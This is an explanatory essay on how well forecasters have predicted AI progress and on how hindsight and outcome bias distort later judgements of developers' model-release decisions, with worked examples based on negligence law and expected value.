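In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people with early dates for human-level AI did about as well as people with late ones, so good short-range forecasts do little to settle when it will arrive.

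Ajeya Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disagreed about the same question in a published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan expected the outside world to limit the pace. An AI agent that books travel, for example, has to learn from real failures, which takes time, and people may not want it tested on them. Cotra feared that companies would use AI mostly to improve AI, so the outside world would see little change until very capable systems arrived. They agreed on some evidence that would count against such a limit, such as models transferring what they learn in games and simulations to messier real tasks.

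### Different events under one name

Forecasters who seem to disagree may be predicting different things. Sarma and colleagues separate three events: a system with a given capability exists, people use it widely, and it measurably changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

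The gaps between these events are hard to forecast from technical trends because they depend on businesses, governments and customers. American factories took two to four decades to become more productive after they first adopted electricity, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. For safety, the first event may be the important one, because a dangerous capability can do harm even while few people have it.

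The wording of a question alone can shift a forecast by decades. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. On the closely related question of when every occupation could be fully automated, the 50 per cent date was 2116.

### Dates for human-level AI

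People have been predicting human-level AI since at least 1950. Armstrong and Sotala took 95 dated predictions from a database of 257 and found that 34 of them put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. One explanation is that a prediction about twenty years ahead makes the forecaster's work seem relevant without much risk of being proved wrong during the forecaster's career.

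Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column, and they agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so the inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong regrouped the predictions, 54 per cent of those by researchers working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers, though the groups were small. The original paper's finding that experts contradicted each other, often by fifty years or more, still stands.

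Surveys put the same question to everyone. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of an even chance of human-level AI by about 2040 to 2050, and a nine-in-ten chance by 2075. But analysts still have to choose how to turn many answers into one date. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that they fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. If one researcher is certain that AI will arrive before 2040 and another is certain that it will arrive after 2100, their average probability that AI has arrived stays at 50 per cent from 2040 to 2100, so an analyst could report any year in that period as the median.

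Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model uses estimates of how much calculation the human brain does as a guide to how much compute an AI would need, then projects when developers will have that much. Suppose they need a million times more than they have now. If the compute they can afford, adjusted for better methods, grows tenfold every five years, they will have enough in 30 years, but if it grows tenfold every two years, they will have enough in 12.

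The brain estimates also make forecasting difficult because they vary so widely. The highest estimate that Carey considered in 2018 was about 350 billion times the lowest. Growth would take 58 years to cover that range at the slower rate and 23 years at the faster one.

Sarma and colleagues report how several of these dates have moved:

| Forecast | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: machines better than people at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
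| AI researchers: every occupation automatable | 2164 (asked in 2022) | 2116 (asked in 2023) |
| Metaculus: AGI, by the site's own definition | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) |
| Biological anchors | About 2050 (in 2020) | About 2030 (others' analyses with newer data) |

The next survey of researchers seems to have continued the trend, judging by the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

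Sarma and colleagues think the shift means more because independent methods agree on its direction. But the methods are less independent than they look, since the survey respondents, the Metaculus users and the people updating Cotra's model all saw the same few years of rapid progress. The shift also doesn't imply that today's dates are still too late, because forecasters who expect to move their date earlier next year should move it now. The revisions do show that the dates were never very precise. The researchers' median moved by 13 years between two surveys a year apart.

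### A milestone that came early

Nobody can yet score most of these forecasts, but mathematics provides a partial test. The LEAP experts disagreed widely about how likely AI was to solve, or help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Their median estimate was 60 per cent, but according to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter put the chance at 81 per cent and another quarter at only 30 per cent.

In November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was that someone would solve the next Millennium problem in September 2031, with only a one-in-four chance of a solution before October 2028 (*Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI*). In June 2026, the median date for AI solving one alone, with the result in a peer-reviewed journal, was still December 2035 (*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?*). Only 61 people had answered the first question and 17 the second.

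OpenAI announced its solution that September. Its model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. According to Scientific American, this was only the second of the seven problems to be solved. The magazine also reported an allegation by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of a method he and a colleague were using on a related one. OpenAI denied the allegation. The dispute bears on how independently the AI worked, but hardly affects the forecasts of when a solution would come.

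A yes-or-no question with a distant deadline can hide a large error in timing. The LEAP forecast was years off, but its probability of 0.6 gives it a fairly good Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The score would have been the same if the solution had come in 2039.

The result was not a fluke. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026, AI had solved five of the 49 unsolved research problems in a FrontierMath collection, and people working with AI had solved five more. These included one of the six problems rated as major advances and one of the three rated as breakthroughs. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 717 open problems from papers that made substantial use of AI, of which 103 were still open and 93 partly solved. That list is a poor guide to AI's success rate because mathematicians are more likely to write papers about problems they have solved, while the FrontierMath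 figure is more useful because it includes failures.

### *What 2026 looks like*, claim by claim

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of AI 2027, published *What 2026 looks like*. It is a story of the next five years, which Kokotajlo wrote by imagining 2022, taking it as given, then imagining 2023, and so on. He expected reality to diverge from it quickly. A story made of 20 independent claims, each 80 per cent likely, has only about a 1 per cent chance of being right throughout, but should get 16 of them right on average. It is therefore fairer to check the claims one by one:

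| Year in the story | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | Right |
| 2023 | Revenue can repay training costs within a year or so | Right |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | Close: Grok-2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | Excitement fades and growth in chatbot users slows | Wrong |
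| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the controls came in late 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories begin to ease the chip shortage | Wrong: it got worse |
| 2024 | AI propaganda spreads widely | Much less than predicted |
| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as experts | Happened in late 2022 |
| 2025 | Developers make models run for longer before answering, in organised groups, instead of making them bigger | Largely right |
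| 2026 | AI assistants do useful economic work | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | Too low |
| 2026 | The internet splits into ideological territories with their own technology | Wrong |
| 2026 | Chatbots talk consistently about their feelings and grievances | Partly right |

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 of Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 right, nine partly right and seven wrong. The share that were fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. One person did the grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and some verdicts are debatable. For example, the evaluation listed the claim that no substantially bigger models would appear in 2024 among his most impressive predictions, but Clara Collier, who went through the essay with him in *Before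 he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger ones.

Kokotajlo also got some outcomes right for the wrong reasons. He expected developers to create AI agents by training language models on games like Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead. The evaluation found the essay too cautious about capabilities, and the essay's predictions for 2026 include nothing like AI solving famous mathematical problems.

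Kokotajlo's published story covers five years and ends with 2026. He later wrote that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over the world that year. Readers can credit him with foreseeing assistants and longer reasoning, but those successes cannot confirm what he drafted for 2027.

### Are technical forecasts more reliable than political ones?

Nardo (2026) argues from this record in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who are good at predicting AI capabilities are much worse at predicting politics and culture. They did well on capabilities by taking trend lines seriously, but no similar trend line shows how voters will react to an accident or whether two governments will negotiate. Nardo finds the same pattern in *AI 2027*. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it predicted that China would be centralising its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026,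 and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

*How did Leo do?* (2026) is weaker evidence for the same view. It checks the predictions in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI by 2027 and an inevitable arms race between the United States and China. An AI model did most of the checking. One reader thought the predictions had held up well, except perhaps the race with China.

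The contrast depends partly on how people classify the claims. Nardo counts revenue and chatbots' talk about their feelings among the mostly technical successes, but revenue depends on customers, and the talk depends on what companies think the public will accept. Kokotajlo also foresaw the fight over chips, which is geopolitics, and was wrong about chip factories, which are engineering. If these four claims are reclassified, the contrast is much weaker.

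Social forecasts are also harder to check than forecasts of training runs, because careful people can disagree about whether, for example, public debate has become more manipulated. Kokotajlo told Collier that his forecast about propaganda had basically missed, but that the true extent of propaganda was very uncertain, since the people running networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

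Both essays were also written by people who expected rapid technical progress, at a time when progress was rapid. If it had stalled, their technical forecasts might look worse than their political ones. People who distrusted the trend lines predicted capabilities poorly, as the superforecasters' forecasts for MATH and the mathematical olympiad show.

Nardo's point still has some force after these objections, because the clearest failures in Kokotajlo's essay concern how people would use capabilities that AI already had. He told Collier that the propaganda techniques he described were technically possible. He had thought that governments, parties and companies were slower to use them than he had feared, but he was no longer sure that was the explanation. Release decisions often depend on forecasts of how people will use a model. Developers can extend a trend to estimate when a model will write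 persuasive text cheaply, but they need a different kind of evidence to predict who will use it to deceive people and whether the deception will work.

### Planning without a date

Long-range forecasts have been most reliable about direction. Forecasters were right when they predicted that more compute would produce more capable models and that a given level of capability would become cheaper. A developer can reasonably plan on both trends continuing for some years. Forecasts can also give a usable rough range of dates when the target is specific and only a few doublings away. Suppose a harmful use needs models that can complete tasks 16 times as long as today's models can. That is four doublings, which take 16 months if task length doubles every four months and 28 months if it doubles every seven. A developer could aim to have safeguards ready in 16 months and measure each new model in the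 meantime. For a target 15 doublings away, the same two rates give five years and almost nine, and the rate is unlikely to stay constant for that long.

A single predicted date years ahead is rarely a good basis for a decision, even when it comes from a careful model. Clark thinks OpenAI foresaw real misuses of GPT-2 but expected them too soon, which is a common error. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating such forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, and deciding in advance what evidence would change the plan. Their examples include AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself and AI automating more than half of AI research. Developers can watch for these events even if they disagree about when they will happen.

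## How does knowing the outcome distort judgement of a decision?

A developer has to decide on a release using rough forecasts, and other people judge the decision later, when they know what happened. Psychologists have found two errors in such judgements. In hindsight bias, which Roese and Vohs (2012) reviewed in *Hindsight Bias*, people who know an event happened overestimate how predictable it was. In outcome bias, people judge a decision by its result, even though the person deciding had the same information whatever the result.

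Suppose careful testing puts the chance that people will seriously misuse a model at 10 per cent. The developer publishes it, and serious misuse follows. A reviewer who now says that anyone could have seen the chance was at least 40 per cent is showing hindsight bias. Another reviewer accepts the 10 per cent but calls the release reckless, and would have called it sensible if nothing had gone wrong. That is outcome bias, and showing this reviewer the original forecast would not help. (The "hindsight neglect" task that OpenAI used with GPT-4 is, despite its name, a test for outcome bias.)

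### Judging the past when you know the ending

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiments on hindsight bias, published in 1975 and reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with a last sentence stating one of the outcomes as fact, so three of these groups received a false ending. These were the average answers about the war from one set of students, with 20 in each group:

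| Outcome | Probability from students told no ending | Probability from students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. Students who had heard an ending gave it a higher probability every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

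This may be reasonable, because news of a British victory is some evidence that the British were stronger than the passage suggested. Fischhoff therefore told other students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it. They still gave that ending a probability 9.2 points higher than students who had not known it. In a third experiment, students guessed what others who knew no ending had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not.

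Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers had become cautious only after sharp reverses. Students told that the British won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those told that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.1. Someone reading a developer's old files could easily do the same, seeing a worried memo about a new model as a clear warning because harm followed, when they would otherwise have seen it as routine caution.

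People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. After the visits, they unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months.

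The distortion could be large. According to the line Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, a student who had given an event a 30 per cent chance would typically remember saying about 65 per cent if the event seemed to have happened, and 26 per cent if it seemed not to have. The downward shift was much less consistent and might have been chance.

Misremembering forecasts makes it harder to learn from surprises. Students believed that 10 per cent of the events they had called impossible had happened, but they remembered calling hardly any of those events impossible. Fischhoff and Beyth describe a forecaster who gives an event a 30 per cent chance, is caught unprepared when it happens, and later remembers saying 50 per cent. The forecaster resolves to be ready for 50 per cent risks in future, and is caught unprepared again by the next 30 per cent risk.

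### Rating the choice itself

To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, kept the probabilities of each outcome fixed by stating them. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and extend his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind this and similar decisions, from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The doctor's decision scored 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

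Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not and one was unsure, but those seven had still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight wrongly believed they had ignored the outcomes.

Doctors might know things that a short description leaves out, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles. They told participants to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled every result and that the person choosing knew nothing more than they did. In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $300. Participants rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30:

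| His choice | What the wheel showed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| The certain $200 | The gamble would have lost | 15.1 |
| The certain $200 | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |

The last two rows are the closest these experiments come to the case of a developer withholding a model. The man took the safe option and received exactly what he expected, but people rated his decision lower when the risk would have paid off. Across all the gambles, the result a person got moved ratings by 9.9 points on average, and the result the person had passed up moved ratings by 5.0.

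### The drawbridge

The law of negligence requires people to judge precautions after an accident, using only what the defendant could have known before it. A common rule, named after the American judge Learned Hand, is that a defendant should have taken a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is what the precaution costs, *P* is the probability of the accident and *L* is the loss it would cause.

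Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people could apply this rule when they knew an accident had happened. Seventy-six Stanford students watched slides and listened to half an hour of recorded testimony about a new drawbridge. A city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if ice or debris began to block the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent.

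One group of students heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before any flood, and 24 per cent of them wanted to hire the operator. The other students heard almost identical evidence as a trial. They were told that the city had not hired anyone, that a loose barge had lodged under the bridge in the first winter, and that the river had flooded a bakery. Of this second group, 57 per cent found the city responsible.

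Unlike a planning hearing, a trial is also about blame, and Kamin and Rachlinski accept that this may have made some difference. They also point out that the experiment cannot show which group estimated the risk better, since people may underestimate disasters that have not happened yet. Either way, a city that did what most people thought reasonable beforehand would probably have lost its case.

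### How strong is the evidence?

The average hindsight bias is fairly small. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which is about the same size when converted to a correlation.

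Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a database of repeated experiments, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues' successful 2021 attempt had 890 participants. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not.

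Outcome bias has held up better in replication. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated Baron and Hershey's first experiment with 692 people. Each person saw only one version of a case, so they could not compare a success with a matching failure. The effect was larger than in the original, and appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not count.

To compare these results, imagine picking one person at random from each of the two groups in a study. For hindsight bias, the last column gives the chance that the person who knew the outcome rates it as more likely. For outcome bias, it gives the chance that the person told of a success rates the decision more highly. With no bias, it would be 50 per cent. (The conversion assumes that answers follow a bell curve.)

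| Evidence | Bias | Effect in standard deviations | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham | Hindsight | About 0.35 | 60% |
| Guilbault and colleagues | Hindsight | 0.39 | 61% |
| Chen and colleagues | Hindsight | 0.60 | 66% |
| Seda and colleagues | Hindsight | 0.12 | 53% |
| *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* | Outcome | 0.77 to 1.1 | 71–78% |

Many people in these studies showed little or no bias, so it would be wrong to dismiss a critic of a past release just because the critic knows how it turned out. The better-supported worry is outcome bias, which remains even when everyone agrees on what the odds were.

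### Reckless releases and silly precautions

These biases can count against a developer whether it releases a model or withholds it. The release looks reckless if harm follows, and the precaution looks silly if no harm does.

Suppose twenty models each have a 5 per cent chance of causing one serious harm if released, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. A developer that releases all twenty will make, on average, one decision that looks reckless in hindsight. A developer that withholds all twenty will make about nineteen that look pointless. These impressions don't show which policy is better. If withholding a model deprives its users of 1 unit of benefit, and a harm is as bad as losing 40 units, then withholding all twenty loses 20 units and prevents an average of 40 units of harm. If a harm is only as bad as losing 10 units, the developer should release them all, and a release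 that causes harm is still a reasonable decision.

The experiments suggest that people judge decisions more harshly when harm follows. Ratings in the gambles depended more on what happened than on what might have happened, and the Nixon students' memories shifted more reliably for events than for non-events. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein et al., 2016) describes a case in which an Italian court, in October 2012, sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in jail for manslaughter because they had failed to warn the public of an earthquake that killed 300 people. The paper suggests that hindsight bias may have contributed to this first verdict in the case. With most precautions, unlike in the gambles, nobody learns what the other choice would have brought, so critics of a decision to withhold a model can imagine that releasing it would have been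 harmless, while defenders of the decision can imagine a disaster.

### When the precaution worked

When a precaution works, the harm it prevents never happens, so the best evidence that it was needed is missing. Suppose the city had hired the bridge operator, who saw the barge coming and raised the bridge in time. The bakery would have stayed dry, and a councillor looking at the accounts might think the $100,000 had been wasted because there was no flood.

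How much a quiet year shows therefore depends on what the developer did. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that a model is dangerous or safe. A dangerous model has an 80 per cent chance of causing visible harm within a year if anyone can use it, and a 10 per cent chance if only selected partners can. A safe model causes none. If a year passes without harm after a general release, the chance that the model was dangerous falls to

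(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

If the developer had limited the model to partners, the chance after the same quiet year would be

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

which is almost where the reviewer began. A critic who says that nothing happened, so the fear was groundless, has very little to go on. The same is true of a developer who says that nothing happened, so the precaution worked, because anyone could say that about any precaution, including a useless one.

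The bridge operator's log would be better evidence, because it would show whether a barge ever came down the river. For a model, reviewers can look at what happened when another developer released a comparable model, whether users tried to misuse the hosted version, and whether anyone used the delay to repair a weakness. But a repaired weakness shows only that an attack was possible, since perhaps nobody would have tried it.

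Forecast scores can also mislead when a warning changes the decision. A forecaster who warns of a 70 per cent chance of harm, and persuades a developer to withhold a model, gets a poor Brier score of 0.49 when no harm occurs, although the warning may have been right. Forecasting what will happen if the developer publishes the model would be fairer, but nobody can score that forecast if the developer withholds it.

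### What an outcome can fairly teach

Some of what looks like hindsight bias is reasonable, because outcomes are evidence. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue, putting each ball back after it is drawn. After two draws of each colour, the estimated chance of blue on the next draw is 50 per cent. If that ball is blue, the estimate for the following draw should rise, to 57 per cent if every mixture was equally likely at the start. In the same way, serious misuse of one model should make people expect more misuse of similar models. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) follows up a 2023 study in which hindsight bias appeared alongside better estimates of things people had not yet judged, so some of the bias may be a side effect of learning.

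An outcome can also be evidence of what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey accept this use of outcomes when the record of what the decision-maker knew is unavailable. If a company keeps its safety tests secret and its release goes badly, outsiders have some reason to suspect that the test results were worrying. But one bad outcome is weak evidence if careful companies sometimes have bad outcomes too.

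These points don't account for the experimental results. The person choosing in the roulette experiment could not have had private information. Fischhoff's third group had to estimate what other students had answered, and how a war in 1814 ended could not have affected those answers.

Baron and Hershey also tried a case in which the outcome did carry useful information, and people used it badly. A student wins money by drawing a red card, from either an ordinary deck, which is half red, or a mystery deck with an unknown mixture. The student draws first from the mystery deck and then switches to the ordinary one. If the first card was red, switching is a mistake, because that card suggests the mystery deck is more than half red. If it was black, switching is right. Of the 29 people who saw the student win twice, and so switch when it was a mistake, 13 became more willing to let the student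 choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who saw the student lose twice, after switching correctly, three became more willing and 12 less.

Roese and Vohs distinguish learning, which applies new knowledge to later decisions, from bias, which uses it to judge earlier ones. A doctor should use today's X-ray to treat a patient, but it is unfair to use it to show that another doctor should have seen the tumour in an earlier X-ray that looked normal. If users discover a new way of questioning a model that brings out a dangerous ability, developers should test for it from then on. The discovery counts against the original developer only if the technique was already known, or if a reasonable search at the time would have found it. A bad outcome is a good reason to look back for warnings, but only those available before the decision can count against the people who made it.

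### Remedies

Warning people about hindsight bias does very little to reduce it. Kamin and Rachlinski gave half of their mock jurors instructions from the judge, who reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of the ways things could have gone differently. Of these jurors, 56 per cent found the city responsible, compared with 58 per cent of those who had no warning. Earlier researchers had asked people to try harder or paid them for unbiased answers, also without success. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concluded that warnings have "no discernible effect", but that helping people to reconstruct how things looked at the time might work.

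Giving people a specific task is more promising. In the studies that reduced the bias, participants had to state reasons why other outcomes could have happened, or list facts that supported those outcomes. Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors only had to imagine alternatives, and may not have done so. A panel reviewing a harmful release could explain in writing how the same release might have passed without incident, using only documents that predate it. A panel reviewing a delay that now looks needless could explain how an earlier release might have gone wrong.

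The most thorough remedy is to hide the outcome from the people judging the decision. Legal scholars have suggested splitting trials so that jurors decide whether a defendant was careless before they hear what happened, but jurors can usually guess that there was an accident, because otherwise there would be no trial. A company could do better with its own decisions by having outsiders grade them before anyone knows the result.

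A developer could also write down its forecasts, with probabilities and reasons, when it decides. It needs the written record because making a forecast does not by itself prevent the distortion. Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to recall predictions they had written about Nixon's trips, without letting them look at what they had written. They asked other students, who had made no predictions, what they would have said beforehand. Both groups' answers were distorted in much the same way.

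## By what standard should a past release decision be judged?

Suppose a review panel looks only at what a developer had on file when it published a model. The panel still has to choose a standard. It could ask what the developer believed about the risk, what it would have learned from a reasonable inquiry, whether it followed a sound procedure, or simply whether anyone was hurt. These standards can give different verdicts on the same release:

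| What happened | Belief | Reasonable inquiry | Procedure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tested thoroughly and found little risk, but serious harm followed | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| It ran no tests and sincerely expected no harm. Tests would have shown a serious risk, but no harm followed | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| It ran no tests and sincerely expected no harm. Tests would have shown little risk, and no harm followed | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
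| It completed its usual review, which left out a well-known kind of misuse, and that misuse followed | Pass | Fail | Pass on paper | Fail |

A developer can act only on what it thinks is true, and releasing a model it believes is harmless is different from releasing one it expects to cause harm. But if reviewers judge only by belief, a developer does best by not looking for problems. A company that will profit from a release has a reason to believe the release is safe, and that belief may be sincere. Outsiders also have trouble finding out what a company believed.

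If developers are judged by what a reasonable inquiry would have found, they gain nothing by not looking. But it is hard to decide how much inquiry is reasonable, because a developer could always have run one more test, and a panel that knows how the harm happened can easily name the test that would have caught it. One fair limit is to expect a test only when it costs less than the damage it would prevent on average. Suppose a test costs $200,000 and has a 5 per cent chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise do $20 million of damage. It saves $1 million on average, so the developer should run it. If the chance is one in 2,000, the average saving is $10,000, and skipping the test is reasonable even if that flaw later causes harm.

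Reviewers can check a developer's procedure before anyone knows how the release will turn out, by asking whether the developer wrote down the risks, consulted people with no stake in the release, and gave someone the authority to stop it. But companies design their own procedures, and can produce extensive paperwork to support a decision they have already made.

One reason to judge a release decision by its outcome is that people hurt by the release need help whatever the developer expected. Outsiders can also see many outcomes without access to private files, and a developer that expects to answer for the results has a reason to use everything it knows. But a developer cannot know the outcome when it decides, and the outcome depends partly on luck.

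### Should luck count?

The philosopher Thomas Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) gave many of the standard examples of this problem. In one, two drivers neglect to have their brakes checked, and a child runs in front of one of them and is killed. The drivers are equally negligent, but only one will blame himself for a death. This difference in blame conflicts with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle, that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control.

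Nagel found the principle persuasive but thought people could not consistently live by it. He wrote that when someone makes a serious decision under uncertainty, "how things turn out determines what he has done". His example is Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who signed the Munich agreement with Hitler in 1938. If Hitler had died soon after occupying the Sudetenland, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, but Munich would not be remembered as a great moral disaster.

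People can make judgements that depend on the outcome before they know the outcome, so these judgements are more than a change of mood after the event. Someone who has left a baby in a bath with the water running knows, while racing upstairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if not. Similarly, a developer could say before releasing a model that it will have done something terrible if attackers use the model to shut down a hospital.

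Bernard Williams went further in a 1976 essay, also called *Moral Luck*, which The Information Philosopher reproduces. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family in need to develop his art. Nobody can know beforehand whether the painter will succeed, and Williams argued that only success could justify the choice. A rule that excused anyone convinced of their own genius would reward "obstinacy and fatuous self-delusion". That is also a good objection to judging developers by what they believed.

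Williams thought only some failures would show the painter to be wrong. If he turned out to lack talent, the project itself would have failed. If an injury on the journey stopped him from painting, he would never know whether he had been right. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights because it expects researchers to find and repair software flaws faster than attackers can use them. If attackers prove faster, the developer's reasoning was wrong. If an unrelated lawsuit stops the researchers from working, the plan still fails, but the failure doesn't show that the reasoning was bad.

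The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* rejects Williams's main claim. On the usual view, whether the painter's choice was rational depends on what he had reason to believe at the time. If he had never painted anything and just felt he had greatness in him, later success would not make the choice rational.

Williams replied to this view with the case of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel a special regret that a bystander would not, and Williams thought a theory based only on the information available at the time could not explain it. But according to the encyclopedia, drivers can almost never be sure they did everything possible, so the regret makes sense without any appeal to luck.

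The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a distinction that is more useful for release decisions. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman separates how much a person is responsible for from how blameworthy the person is. If two developers take the same unreasonable risk and only one model causes harm, they are equally to blame, but the developer whose model caused harm is responsible for more and should do more to warn people, repair the damage and compensate victims. On this view, whether a developer deserves blame depends on whether it made reasonable inquiries.

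### When delay is worth its cost

To judge what a reasonable developer would have done, reviewers need to compare the harm that a delay could have prevented with the benefits that users would have lost. Delay is worthwhile if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *b* × *t*

where *p*₀ is the chance of serious harm if the developer releases the model now, *p*₁ is the chance if it releases the model after the delay, *L* is the size of the harm, *b* is the benefit from each month of use, and *t* is the delay in months. This is Learned Hand's rule for negligence, with delay as the precaution.

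Suppose the model would provide 2 units of benefit a month, so that a six-month delay costs 12 units, and serious harm would cost 200:

| Chance of harm if released now | Chance after six months | Expected harm averted | Benefit forgone | Is delay worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 20 | 12 | Yes |
| 10% | 5% | 10 | 12 | No |
| 20% | 18% | 4 | 12 | No |

In the last row, the developer is right that the model is dangerous but wrong to delay, because the delay does little to make the release safer. If nobody uses the six months to repair software, improve filters or warn likely victims, the developer has mostly postponed the harm.

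Reviewers can use the model without an exact probability. If a six-month delay would halve the chance of harm, the delay is worthwhile whenever *p*₀ is above 12 per cent, so reviewers only have to decide whether a reasonable estimate at the time would have been above that figure.

The hardest part is putting harms and benefits on one scale. The benefits include more than sales. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, argues that open weights let people outside AI companies do safety research that requires altering a model or examining its internal workings, and make the public more aware of what AI can do. The people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed. A total of 20 against 12 doesn't show who gains and who loses, so two reviewers could agree on every number and still disagree about what the developer should have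 done.

### What waiting can teach

A developer that publishes weights cannot take them back, so it should also count the value of what it might learn by waiting. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. Publishing the weights would bring 30 units of benefit, but would also cause 100 units of harm if the model is dangerous. The expected gain is 10 units (30 − 0.2 × 100), so publishing is better than never releasing the model.

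Now suppose three months of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, at a cost of 3 units of benefit. The developer would publish only if the model passed:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 30 − 0.2 × 100 | 10 |
| Wait, with tests that catch every dangerous model | 0.8 × 27 | 21.6 |
| Wait, with tests that catch half of dangerous models | 0.9 × 27 − 0.1 × 100 | 14.3 |
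| Wait without testing, then publish | 27 − 0.2 × 100 | 7 |
| Offer hosted access now and switch off a dangerous model early | 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 | 22 |

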